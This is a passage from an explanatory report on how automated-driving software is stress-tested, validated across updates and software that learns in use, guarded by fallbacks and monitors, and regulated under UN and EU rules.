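| Diffusion model | 300 | 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Two thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.15%, so random sampling had not shown that the truck was safe. AST found crashes efficiently, but they were much less likely to occur, and nearly all followed the same pattern. The diffusion model found only nine crashes, but these were more varied and more plausible.

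It is hard to say how plausible these crashes are, because the researchers did not measure the errors of real sensors. They assumed the largest typical error that a safety specification would allow, which along the road was 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 1.4 m at 20 m. A truck with better sensors might never have these crashes.

AST has long tended to find useless crashes. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the program controlled pedestrians at a crossing. In two of three set-ups, it made a pedestrian walk into the car, which gave the developers nothing to fix. The third exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

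In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used a program to find 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian approached a car that had already stopped. They then added a reward for failures unlike those already found. With this reward, the program found four cases in which a car came too close to a pedestrian and six in which one car came too close to the other, but the pedestrian still caused the remaining 15.

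Warner and colleagues instead classified the crashes afterwards, counting four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than 7 m/s², and the other five as planner failures. This test may be too lenient. Almost any crash becomes unavoidable in its last moments, and on average the required braking exceeded 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before impact. The time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier, so the truck might have avoided some of the four crashes by braking sooner.

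### Traffic that reacts

Other road users can follow a fixed path or respond to what the tested vehicle does. Reactive traffic is closer to reality and makes the course of a test less predictable. It can also be adversarial, meaning that the other vehicles try to cause trouble. Li and colleagues collected results on who caused the crashes in several kinds of simulated test:

| Other traffic | Crashes examined | Caused by the other traffic |
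|---|---|---|
| Constant speeds from random starting points | 1,109 | 100% |
| Fixed paths found by search (DriveFuzz) | 31 | 32% |
| Reactive traffic found by search (AV-Fuzzer) | 192 | 79% |
| Reactive traffic trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |

The crashes come from different studies, which may have assigned blame differently, but the range is so wide that a raw crash count from such a test means very little. Li and colleagues recommend scenarios in which the other vehicle has priority and obeys the traffic rules, so that the tested vehicle has to give way. In a cut-in, for example, the automated vehicle could be the one merging. This makes it much easier to assign blame, but it leaves out the many rule-breaking drivers an automated vehicle will meet.

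Some recent test systems have adjustable opponents. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* uses a difficulty factor, with examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that can combine virtual and physical vehicles and makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the tested vehicle performs well.

This finds a vehicle's limits efficiently, but two vehicles no longer take the same test. A good vehicle might crash as often as a poor one because it faced harder traffic. To compare them fairly, testers would have to report the difficulty at which each began to fail, or run both at the same fixed settings.

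### Scenarios from language models

All of these methods need someone to decide what can vary, so a search over gaps and speeds will never add roadworks. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used the language model GPT 5.2 to build new types of scenario from crash reports submitted to NHTSA. The model first rewrote each report without irrelevant details. It then turned the text into values for a simulator, such as speeds and gaps, and adjusted them based on how close the vehicles came to each other in a trial run.

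The researchers grouped the reports into 20 clusters and made one scenario for each, so that a small number of tests would cover a wide range of crashes. They report that the 20 scenarios exposed failures in a simple driving model. But of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable description, and only 235 involved the movements the researchers had chosen to simulate: going straight, turning left and turning right. Our cut-in would have been excluded because it involves changing lanes. About 91% of the selected crashes happened at intersections.

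The model also replaced crashes that did not suit the simulator with plausible alternatives. That is reasonable for finding faults, but the new scenarios are no longer records of real crashes. Nobody knows how often they occur, so they cannot provide the *p* for importance sampling.

Language models are also poor at fine adjustments. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) observed that a model asked for a number between 0 and 100 tends to give a round one such as 50 and rarely one like 51.7. If a vehicle crashes only when the gap is between 11 and 12 m, a model that tries 10 and 15 will miss the crash. Their system therefore uses the language model for larger changes and makes small ones at random.

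World models, which are networks trained to predict how a scene will develop, can generate both the events in a scenario and what the vehicle's cameras would see. They could make unusual scenarios look more realistic, but a tester would have to check whether a failure came from the vehicle or from an error in the generated scene, such as another car vanishing for a moment.

### Repeating a test with random events

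Simulators generate chance events from a seed, so a tester who records the seed, the software versions and the vehicle's starting state can usually repeat a random scenario. In AST, the learning program chooses all the uncertain events, so replaying its choices can also reproduce the scenario. Some simulators, including CARLA, still vary slightly between runs with the same seed.

Reactive traffic makes it harder to compare two software releases. If the new release brakes a little earlier, the other cars respond differently and the two runs soon diverge. Replaying the old traffic exactly would keep the other cars on the same paths, but they would no longer react. It is usually better to run both releases on the same few thousand random seeds and compare how often each fails. Comparing the two runs from a single seed is still useful for understanding an individual failure.

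To prevent developers from tuning a vehicle to the test, testers can publish the ranges and some examples, so that manufacturers know what the test demands, but withhold the seeds that determine the exact scenarios in the official runs. After the test, they can release the seeds so that the manufacturer can reproduce every failure. The next test would then use new seeds. This works only if the ranges are wide enough, because a developer can still tune a car to the whole range and neglect everything outside it.

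### What coverage measures can claim

A tester who has found no failures needs to know how much the test covered. For conventional software, a common measure is the share of the code that ran. Kim and colleagues' search ran 83.6% of the functions in Apollo's planner and covered 63.2% of its decision outcomes, the ways the program can branch. The search did not test the remaining 37% of outcomes. Covering an outcome also doesn't show that it is safe, because code can run and still do the wrong thing.

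Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. A network like ALVINN carries out the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road would give full coverage. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a network's units a test activates instead, but activating a unit doesn't show that the network interpreted the scene correctly.

Testers can also measure coverage of the scenario itself. If a scenario has ten parameters with ten values each, around 200 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values from different parameters, such as rain with a 12 m gap. These runs would catch many faults with a tiny fraction of the ten billion runs needed to test every combination. But any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 200 runs can include at most a fifth of them. A fault that appears only in rain, at dusk and with a 12 m gap would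 probably go unnoticed.

Any such percentage also depends on the list of parameters. If the list omits flooded roads, a test can reach 100% without including any. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), who reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, know of no method that defines an operational design domain (ODD) completely. The percentage of the ODD that a test covers therefore can't be calculated reliably. A more defensible claim would be, for example, that the vehicle passed in this simulator under every pair of ten listed conditions.

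Random routes cover rare places poorly. Li and colleagues note that CARLA's ten built-in maps have only two roundabouts in total, so a long random drive might include none.

### Judging a run with several right answers

A tester also has to decide whether the vehicle did the right thing, and often more than one action is acceptable. Kim and colleagues give the example of a stationary vehicle ahead, where a car might wait, change lanes, or pull out briefly and return. Scoring the car against a single correct answer would fail good driving.

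One solution is to check only for clearly bad outcomes: a collision, getting stuck, or not completing the trip. These checks leave the car free to choose how to drive, but they would pass a car that swerves across two lanes without hitting anything. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Jahangirova and colleagues that combines 26 measures of driving quality to catch such cases. Someone still has to set the threshold for bad driving on each measure.

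Formal rules can help assign blame. Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which calculates a minimum safe distance from both cars' speeds, their braking and the response time. With the values they used, a car at 30 m/s needs to stay at least 20 m behind one at 25 m/s if it responds instantly, and 37 m behind if it takes half a second to respond. Whether a cut-in that leaves 30 m counts as safe therefore depends on the response time assumed for the software.

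The RSS rules can also penalise sensible driving. If a car cuts in 12 m ahead and is travelling 5 m/s slower, braking at 1.3 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash. But with the values Corso and colleagues chose, the rules require braking at 6.9 m/s² or more until the safe distance is restored, which could surprise the driver behind. They used the rules to steer their search towards crashes in which the car had behaved improperly, not to decide whether ordinary driving was acceptable.

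The driver who cuts in at 12 m may be at fault, yet an attentive human would brake and avoid the crash. Zhong, Tang and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle must also avoid such crashes if it is to be safer than people. For each collision, a tester should therefore record separately who caused it and whether the vehicle could have prevented it.

Comparing two runs can expose the lack of "rationality" described earlier, even when nobody can say what the right action is. Something is clearly wrong if the vehicle brakes safely for a car that cuts in 12 m ahead but, with everything else the same, hits one that cuts in 20 m ahead.

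## How can a system be validated if it keeps changing after the test?

A test result applies to the version of the software that was tested. After an update, or after a car has adjusted its own parameters, testers have to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. This matters most for the rarest and worst failures, because measuring them takes more driving than most versions will ever do.

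### 275 million miles for one version

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The human rate in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for passes in a row. If *F* is the chance of a fatal crash in each mile, 95% confidence requires *n* miles without a death, where:

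(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

When *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so *n* is about 3/*F*. With *F* = 0.0000000109, that comes to 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is below a set limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. About 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate below 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

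The formula assumes that *F* never changes, so all the miles must come from one version of the software in one mix of conditions. If the 100-car fleet received new software every two months, each version would drive about 3.7 million miles, or 1.3% of the required distance. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the required distance, but they come from many releases. Even if there had been no deaths in those miles, they would not establish the claim for the current release.

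*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires test miles to come from the same version. It says data from earlier versions is probably unusable for learned components, because nobody can explain well enough how those components work. The calculation is still useful as a best case. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that a claim was clearly too optimistic if it fails even assuming nothing has changed.

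### How much confidence an old version can lend a new one

Discarding all earlier experience after every update seems wasteful, especially if the update was small. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much of that experience a developer can keep. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of confidence and revises it as evidence comes in. In their conservative version, the developer states only beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

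In their main example, the developer is 90% confident before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Simulation and a well-verified safety subsystem might justify this. In the worst case, the other 10% is the chance that the car is just barely worse than a human, which is the hardest kind of failure to notice. The odds that the car is safe enough are therefore 9 to 1 at the start, and driving without a death improves them:

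odds after *n* miles = odds before × *e*^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

Here *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is a hundredth of it. 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so *n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *ε*), or about 69 million miles. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the reduction comes entirely from the developer's starting confidence. With a starting confidence of 10%, the car would need 476 million miles.

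Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the developer replaces it with version B. How far B must drive to reach the same 95% depends on how confident the developer is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last row, B needs more driving than A did, even though A had no earlier version to rely on. This is because A starts with 90% confidence in the calculation, while B benefits from that confidence only through the comparison with A. A one-in-five doubt about the comparison removes most of the benefit.

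The result therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to know. A developer could try to support that number with a record of past updates, but according to the earlier table of consecutive passes, a claim of 99% would need 299 updates in a row that did not reduce safety. Someone would also have to establish that each update was harmless. The school bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release shows that a plausible improvement can make some situations worse.

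The method also has a strange side effect. Too many safe miles with the old version (A) reduce confidence in the new one (B). Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this to the wording of the assumption. If the assumption is that B is "80% likely to be no worse than A", the worst case includes a 20% chance that A is nearly perfect and B is not. Billions of safe miles with A give that case more weight because they make it more likely that A is nearly perfect.

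They avoid the problem by making the stronger assumption that B is probably no worse than A, whatever A's true failure rate is. This is reasonable if B is simply A with an extra safety device that can only prevent accidents. More miles with A then keep raising confidence in B, but until B has been driven too, that confidence cannot exceed the developer's confidence that B is no worse than A. The assumption is harder to defend for a retrained network, which may behave differently in any situation.

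A change of surroundings poses the same problem even if the software doesn't change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car tested in winter and then used in summer in the same city. In that example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The inputs are invented, and the researchers leave software updates for future work.

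A company still needs a way to accumulate its first 69 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose expanding in stages, with safe driving by a small fleet serving as evidence for deploying a somewhat larger one. At each stage, the company needs confidence only in the safety of the limited driving it plans next, and a mistaken judgement exposes fewer people to risk.

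### Regression tests and silent running

Most faults in an update should show up long before anyone counts deaths. A careful regression test would go roughly as follows:

1. Record which version of each component took which test.
2. Run the old and new software on the same scenarios.
3. List every scenario that the old version passed and the new one failed.
4. Repeat any other test whose assumptions the update has changed.
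5. Add scenarios for newly discovered faults, and keep them for all later versions.

The third step matters because a higher total can hide new failures. If the old version passes 900 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 920, the update may have fixed 70 failures and introduced 50 new ones.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots in general, recommends marking a safety check as out of date whenever a component it depends on changes. Suppose a limiter allows steering commands up to 1.0, and an update then changes the scale so that 1.0 means 15 degrees instead of 10. The limiter's code is the same, but it now allows sharper turns. New hardware can have a similar effect, and reinstalling the old software would not undo that effect.

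*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses non-inferiority tests for updates that AI agents generate for themselves. These tests check whether the new version could be worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If the old and new versions of a driving system each pass 95% of 1,000 independent runs, the results rule out only a fall in the pass rate of more than about 1.6 percentage points. A much smaller fall could still matter on public roads. Small losses can also add up, so if every update may be one point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the pass rate by ten points. Developers can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed reference version. Even then, as the paper acknowledges, passing such tests doesn't mean that every kind of failure is under control.

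A developer can also run the new software in shadow mode, where the old version drives while the new one receives the same live sensor data and calculates what it would have done. Engineers then examine where the two versions disagree. In Austin, running the August release this way might have revealed that it would have driven on when the old version waited for a school bus, if the trial had included enough school buses.

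Silent running exposes nobody to the new software's mistakes, but it is an open-loop test, so engineers have to simulate what the new version's actions would have led to, with uncertain results. After a good silent trial, they therefore usually let the new version drive a small part of the fleet.

### Limiting what can change

Limits on adaptation, such as the fixed range for the grip estimate, reduce the number of possible systems that testers have to consider. A limit on each step is weaker than a limit on the total change. Fang and colleagues' method, for example, limits each parameter only relative to its recent average, so without the reset at the start of each recorded scene, many small steps in one direction could add up to a large change.

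Another approach is to let the car choose only from a list of approved actions. Vassev's *Modeling Self-adaptation* describes a 2018 simulation in which a model car had several possible sequences of actions for a flat tyre near a pedestrian crossing. The software initially gave the highest probability, 0.5, to blocking acceleration, then steering right, then stopping. After feedback from simulated rain, snow and ice, it gave the highest probability to steering right, then stopping, then blocking acceleration, a sequence that had started at 0.2. Testers can examine every sequence on such a list in advance, but not every situation in which the car might choose it. The experiment fed conditions to the software through a command line and did not measure crashes.

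In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2018), Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues suggest tightening the limits on how much the software may change over time, which they call a cool-down. It may change a lot during development, less during installation at the customer's site and least in operation. If it later seems to need a larger change, a person should usually review it first.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that a robot's procedure for improving itself must not be able to alter protected requirements or disable the means of stopping the robot. The paper also describes a safety guarantee by Fulton and Platzer for a system that discards models of the world that conflict with its observations. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is accurate. A car that chooses among five models of tyre grip would have no such guarantee on a surface that none of them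 describes.

### A fallback that stays the same

Engineers can put simpler safeguards around a changing system instead of verifying everything that changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a common three-part design. The main software proposes an action, a checker accepts or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues point out that a simple fallback may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

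It is tempting to conclude that the main software can then change freely. If the checker and fallback prevent 90% of the accidents that the main software would otherwise cause, a safer main software should always make the car safer. But the 90% depends on which mistakes the main software makes. As an invented example:

| | Dangerous situations per million km | Prevented by the fallback | Accidents |
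|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After retraining | 40 | 25 | 15 |

After retraining, the main software is much safer by itself, but the car has 50% more accidents. Retraining removed 60 dangerous situations, most of which the fallback would have handled anyway.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in simulation. They saved a driving network at several stages of training and had each version drive the same scenarios without a safety monitor. They then replayed the drives with a monitor that used a laser scanner and could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They found that some further training made the monitor less effective, and that it could even make the whole car less safe while making the network's own driving safer.

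The simulated car was primitive, and the researchers stopped its training early, so the study can't show how common the effect is in commercial vehicles. The study also left out accidents caused by unnecessary emergency braking. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that better main software always makes a car safer. After an update, testers have to test the whole car, including the fallback, even if the fallback hasn't changed.

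A fixed checker can also cancel the benefit of learning. In the invented grip example, a checker that always assumed a wet road would start braking 40.8 metres before the obstacle and prevent the crash. But it would also start braking at that distance on a dry road, so the car's improved grip estimate would be useless.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A runtime monitor checks the driving software while it is in use and reacts when conditions look unsafe or unfamiliar. It can detect unfamiliar images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder reconstructs the kinds of image it was trained on better than others, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the scene is new. Engineers choose the error threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but produces more false alarms.

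Monitors also go out of date. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) describes one that learns from its own false alarms while the driving network stays frozen. If the monitor raises an alarm but the car stays close to the middle of the lane, the system treats the alarm as probably false. It then retrains the monitor, giving more weight to the images that were hardest to reconstruct.

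Tests of this approach used three simulated tracks, with sunshine as the familiar condition and increasingly heavy rain as the unfamiliar one. In one of the best versions, retraining cut probable false alarms in sunshine from an average of 149 images per track to 3. Judged three seconds ahead, the monitor missed 9% of failures in the rain, down from 27% before retraining.

Those are large improvements, but the retraining used only sunny drives on familiar tracks. The experiment did not follow a monitor through months of changing conditions. Over that time, if a car happens to get through light rain safely, the monitor may learn to treat light rain as normal, then slightly heavier rain, until it no longer warns of the conditions in which the car will crash. Stocco and Tonella leave open how to re-test a retrained monitor before it replaces the old one.

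Measuring a monitor's errors on real roads is also difficult. If it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging every decision with the software version and road conditions, and reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. If only ten of those decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed a fifth of them despite its very low overall error rate. They also show that when a log records failures without separating false alarms from misses, even analysts who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

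Other monitors compare whole collections of images. Bergler and colleagues measured how much the statistics of new images differed from those of the training data. Of the 23 types of object, barriers had the lowest recognition accuracy, 76% against an average of 91%, and they also showed a notably large statistical difference. But the new images came from the same public collection as the training images, so the study did not test a move to new surroundings. The method was also too slow to use while driving and had no threshold for raising an alarm.

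### Letting the tests evolve

If the software keeps changing, a fixed set of tests may become too easy or miss new weaknesses. Gabor and colleagues propose scenario coevolution, in which the tests change along with the system:

1. Developers start with scenarios based on the system's requirements.
2. A search looks for scenarios that the current system handles badly.
3. The system trains on these difficult cases.
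4. The search looks for still harder ones, while developers keep the old scenarios that are still valid and run them again.
5. Testing continues alongside the system after it goes into use.

The search-based methods described earlier could supply the difficult cases. Each scenario also records how the system behaved, whether it met its goals and how well it performed, so developers can see if the system later loses an ability. But the 2018 paper contains only definitions and a proposed process, with no experiment, and its authors say they still need to show that the process is practical.

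The main risk is that the system and the tests improve together in ways that have little to do with real roads. In the grip example, a search limited to the dry track could keep finding faster approaches and shorter gaps. The car would learn to brake later and later and get better at each new test without ever driving on a wet road.

Gabor and colleagues therefore want the final tests to share as little data as possible with the evolving ones. Failures from public roads would also help, because they don't depend on what the search can generate. Developers should also run the newest software on the oldest tests and the oldest software on the newest tests. Otherwise, a steady pass rate could mean that the software and the tests are both improving or that neither is.

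### Central updates and learning in each car

Nearly all of these methods suit software that a company retrains centrally. Central retraining produces only a few versions, so engineers can test each one properly, run it silently and introduce it in stages. Cars that each learn on their own would need the same protections in a different form.

| Method | Central updates | Learning in each car |
|---|---|---|
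| Regression tests | Engineers run them before each release | The car runs them before using a change, or sends the change away for testing |
| Silent running | Thousands of cars can try one new version | The old parameters drive while the new ones run beside them |
| Limits on change | Helpful, but engineers can review larger changes | Essential, for each step and for the total |
| Fallback and monitor | Re-tested with each release | Must work with every version the limits allow |
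| Evolving tests | Run on the company's computers | Need regular reports on how each car has changed |

The biggest difference is the number of versions. If 3,000 cars each changed their driving once a night, the fleet would produce more than a million versions a year, each used for a single day. Nobody could collect meaningful crash statistics for each version or get each one approved. A car could run a short regression test itself, like the check built into Fang and colleagues' method, but such a small check catches few faults.

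One option is for cars to collect experience but leave all changes to the company, which replaces learning in use with central updates. The alternative is to test the learning process itself, since the starting software and the rule for changing it can stay fixed even as the parameters change. Testers could give many simulated cars different histories, such as a year in the desert or a winter of short city trips, and then test them all in the same varied scenarios without resetting what they had learned.

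## What do vehicle rules require of software that learns?

Regulators expect a car's software to stay the same after approval, so they have mostly avoided the problem of validating a car that learns in use. How they can enforce that expectation depends on who checks a vehicle before it goes on sale.

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type and certifies it before the manufacturer may sell it. The European Union, Japan and China use this system, and a later change to a certified function may need further approval. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the national safety standards and needs no permission to sell them. The United States uses this system, and NHTSA can test vehicles already on sale and demand recalls.

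The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, writes vehicle rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's type approvals. Countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, vote on common technical rules but do not have to accept one another's certificates.

### When does an update need a new approval?

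In September 2022, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, discussed software that keeps training while in use, often called online learning. UN Regulation 156 already covered software updates, requiring manufacturers to have a certified process for managing them and a way to identify the software in a vehicle. The session report, included in *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents, records that the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment if the software is relevant to type approval. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) stressed that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. The US expert questioned the need to regulate AI. These statements have no legal force.

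In May 2023, carmakers and their suppliers submitted a position paper that set out a sequence of developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. The ITU expert praised this sequence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), France's expert also welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The ITU expert also advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning in cars. Canada's expert preferred rules that do not depend on the technology.

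In June 2024, WP.29 adopted a milder, non-binding document, WP.29/1182. It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) reports that GRVA downgraded the document from a draft resolution to guidance to reflect how mature the work was, and that WP.29 finally adopted it as "considerations".

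The word "significantly" is also open to wide interpretation. Before the school bus failures, an engineer might reasonably have called Waymo's August 2025 release a minor improvement.

A newer text from WP.29's informal working group on AI is more definite. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, regulated safety systems are not trained incrementally in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again before deploying it as an update under Regulation 156. But this is a reference text, not a regulation. It was still a draft in June 2026, when the United States put some sections in brackets pending domestic consultation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The sentence about field training also describes what manufacturers do and doesn't forbid them to train systems in the field.

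It is unclear how much adaptation the text would cover. An April 2026 draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems (in practice, neural networks) trained with machine learning. The test-time adaptation by Fang and colleagues would count as training in the field because it changes a network's parameters, but a grip estimate that follows a fixed formula probably would not. One such estimate was enough to cause the crash in the invented grip example, so a rule based on this definition would miss some of the risk.

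In October 2026, however, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited "AI management system" covering data, training, testing and changes. One intended benefit, according to GlobalAutoRegs, is avoiding re-approval of model updates. That would make updates faster, but trust in the manufacturer's process would partly replace the principle OICA accepted in 2022.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

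On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted matching rules for automated driving: UN Regulation 185 under its 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) under its 1998 agreement. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Thirteen countries voted for GTR 26.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take 13 of the 62 parties. GTR 26 binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law.

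The two sets of rules have the same main parts:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning documented procedures and responsibilities for safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life, and auditors check it.
- It tests the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It shows that its simulators and other test environments are credible.
- It sets out a safety case that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.
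- It monitors the vehicles after sale and reports on their safety.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The requirements cover normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself. How varied the tests are therefore depends largely on what the manufacturer decides to include and whether the authority finds that choice convincing. Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests.

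A proposal of 10 June, two weeks before the vote, called for manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) gives the wording by paragraph). The model-car simulator, for example, would have needed a warning about unfamiliar backgrounds.

The rules on software updates are less settled. In spring 2026, the drafters' list of topics for further work still included "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. GRVA adopted amendments to Regulation 156 on software identification and updates in September, and the drafters still have time to do more. The unofficial list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) notes that seven parties, including the EU, China and the United States, proposed in November that a second phase should produce its final amendments by January 2029. A guidance document on applying the rules,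 also non-binding, is due for possible adoption in March 2027.

Once Regulation 185 is in force, a manufacturer with an approval from one country will be able to sell the vehicle in the others without further checks, but the approval cannot show that the software drives well there. A system tested in Germany might have an ODD that excludes Japan, where traffic keeps left, and extending the ODD would require new evidence. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that merely receive approved vehicles, and the UK answered that it applied only to those that grant approvals. The drafters list a review of mutual recognition as further work.

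### Fixed limits in the European Union

The EU already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles, and they are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines a review of the manufacturer's safety argument with minimum performance in listed scenarios. For a cut-in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car has moved 30 cm into its lane, is above a threshold:

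threshold = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the closing speed. For vehicles with seated and belted passengers, *β* is a braking rate of 6 m/s², *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full force. The first term is the time equivalent of the braking distance, *v*²/(2*β*), divided by *v*. The other two allow for the delay. Applied to the cut-ins described earlier, with a gap of 12 m, the rule gives:

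| Closing speed | Time to collision | Threshold | Must the vehicle avoid a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.40 s | 0.67 s | Yes |
| 9 m/s | 1.33 s | 1.00 s | Yes |
| 15 m/s | 0.80 s | 1.50 s | No |

The requirement applies in any weather, but only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car can brake at only about 2.9 m/s². At a closing speed of 9 m/s, it would need about 1.8 seconds to avoid a collision by braking, but the rule requires it to handle any cut-in that leaves more than 1.0 second. Unless it can steer around the other car, it has to drive more slowly on ice or exclude ice from its ODD.

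The regulation also addresses the concern that tests may be too narrow. Manufacturers have to generate further scenarios for their own ODD, and the values in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases. The authority can choose tests beyond the listed ones, and simulation may not replace the required physical tests. The manufacturer must show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so a good average cannot offset a serious weakness in one scenario.

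The manufacturer has to declare the countries or areas where the vehicle will operate, including any new area, and the vehicle must follow local traffic rules. It must also recognise when it is reaching the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) and stop safely. This requirement works for a boundary on a map or heavy rain, but less well for an unfamiliar kind of roadworks inside the permitted area.

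The EU text allows for learning in use. It requires a manufacturer that uses "continuous learning algorithms" to document how they process data, rather than to switch them off. Other clauses would make such learning awkward. Software updates have to comply with Regulation 156, and when a software change alters a unit's function in a way that matters to the regulation, the unit's version identification has to change too. The vehicle also records which version was running during a crash or an emergency manoeuvre. If each car had changed its own parameters, the same version number could refer to thousands of different driving systems.

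In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. It opened the way to unlimited sales of these vehicles. Other fully automated vehicles remain under a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. The parking tests place a small object in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve on a ramp. The authority sets the criteria for passing and can add scenarios. Manufacturers also need a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, so rearranging a car park could require reviewing the evidence again.

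### China and the United States

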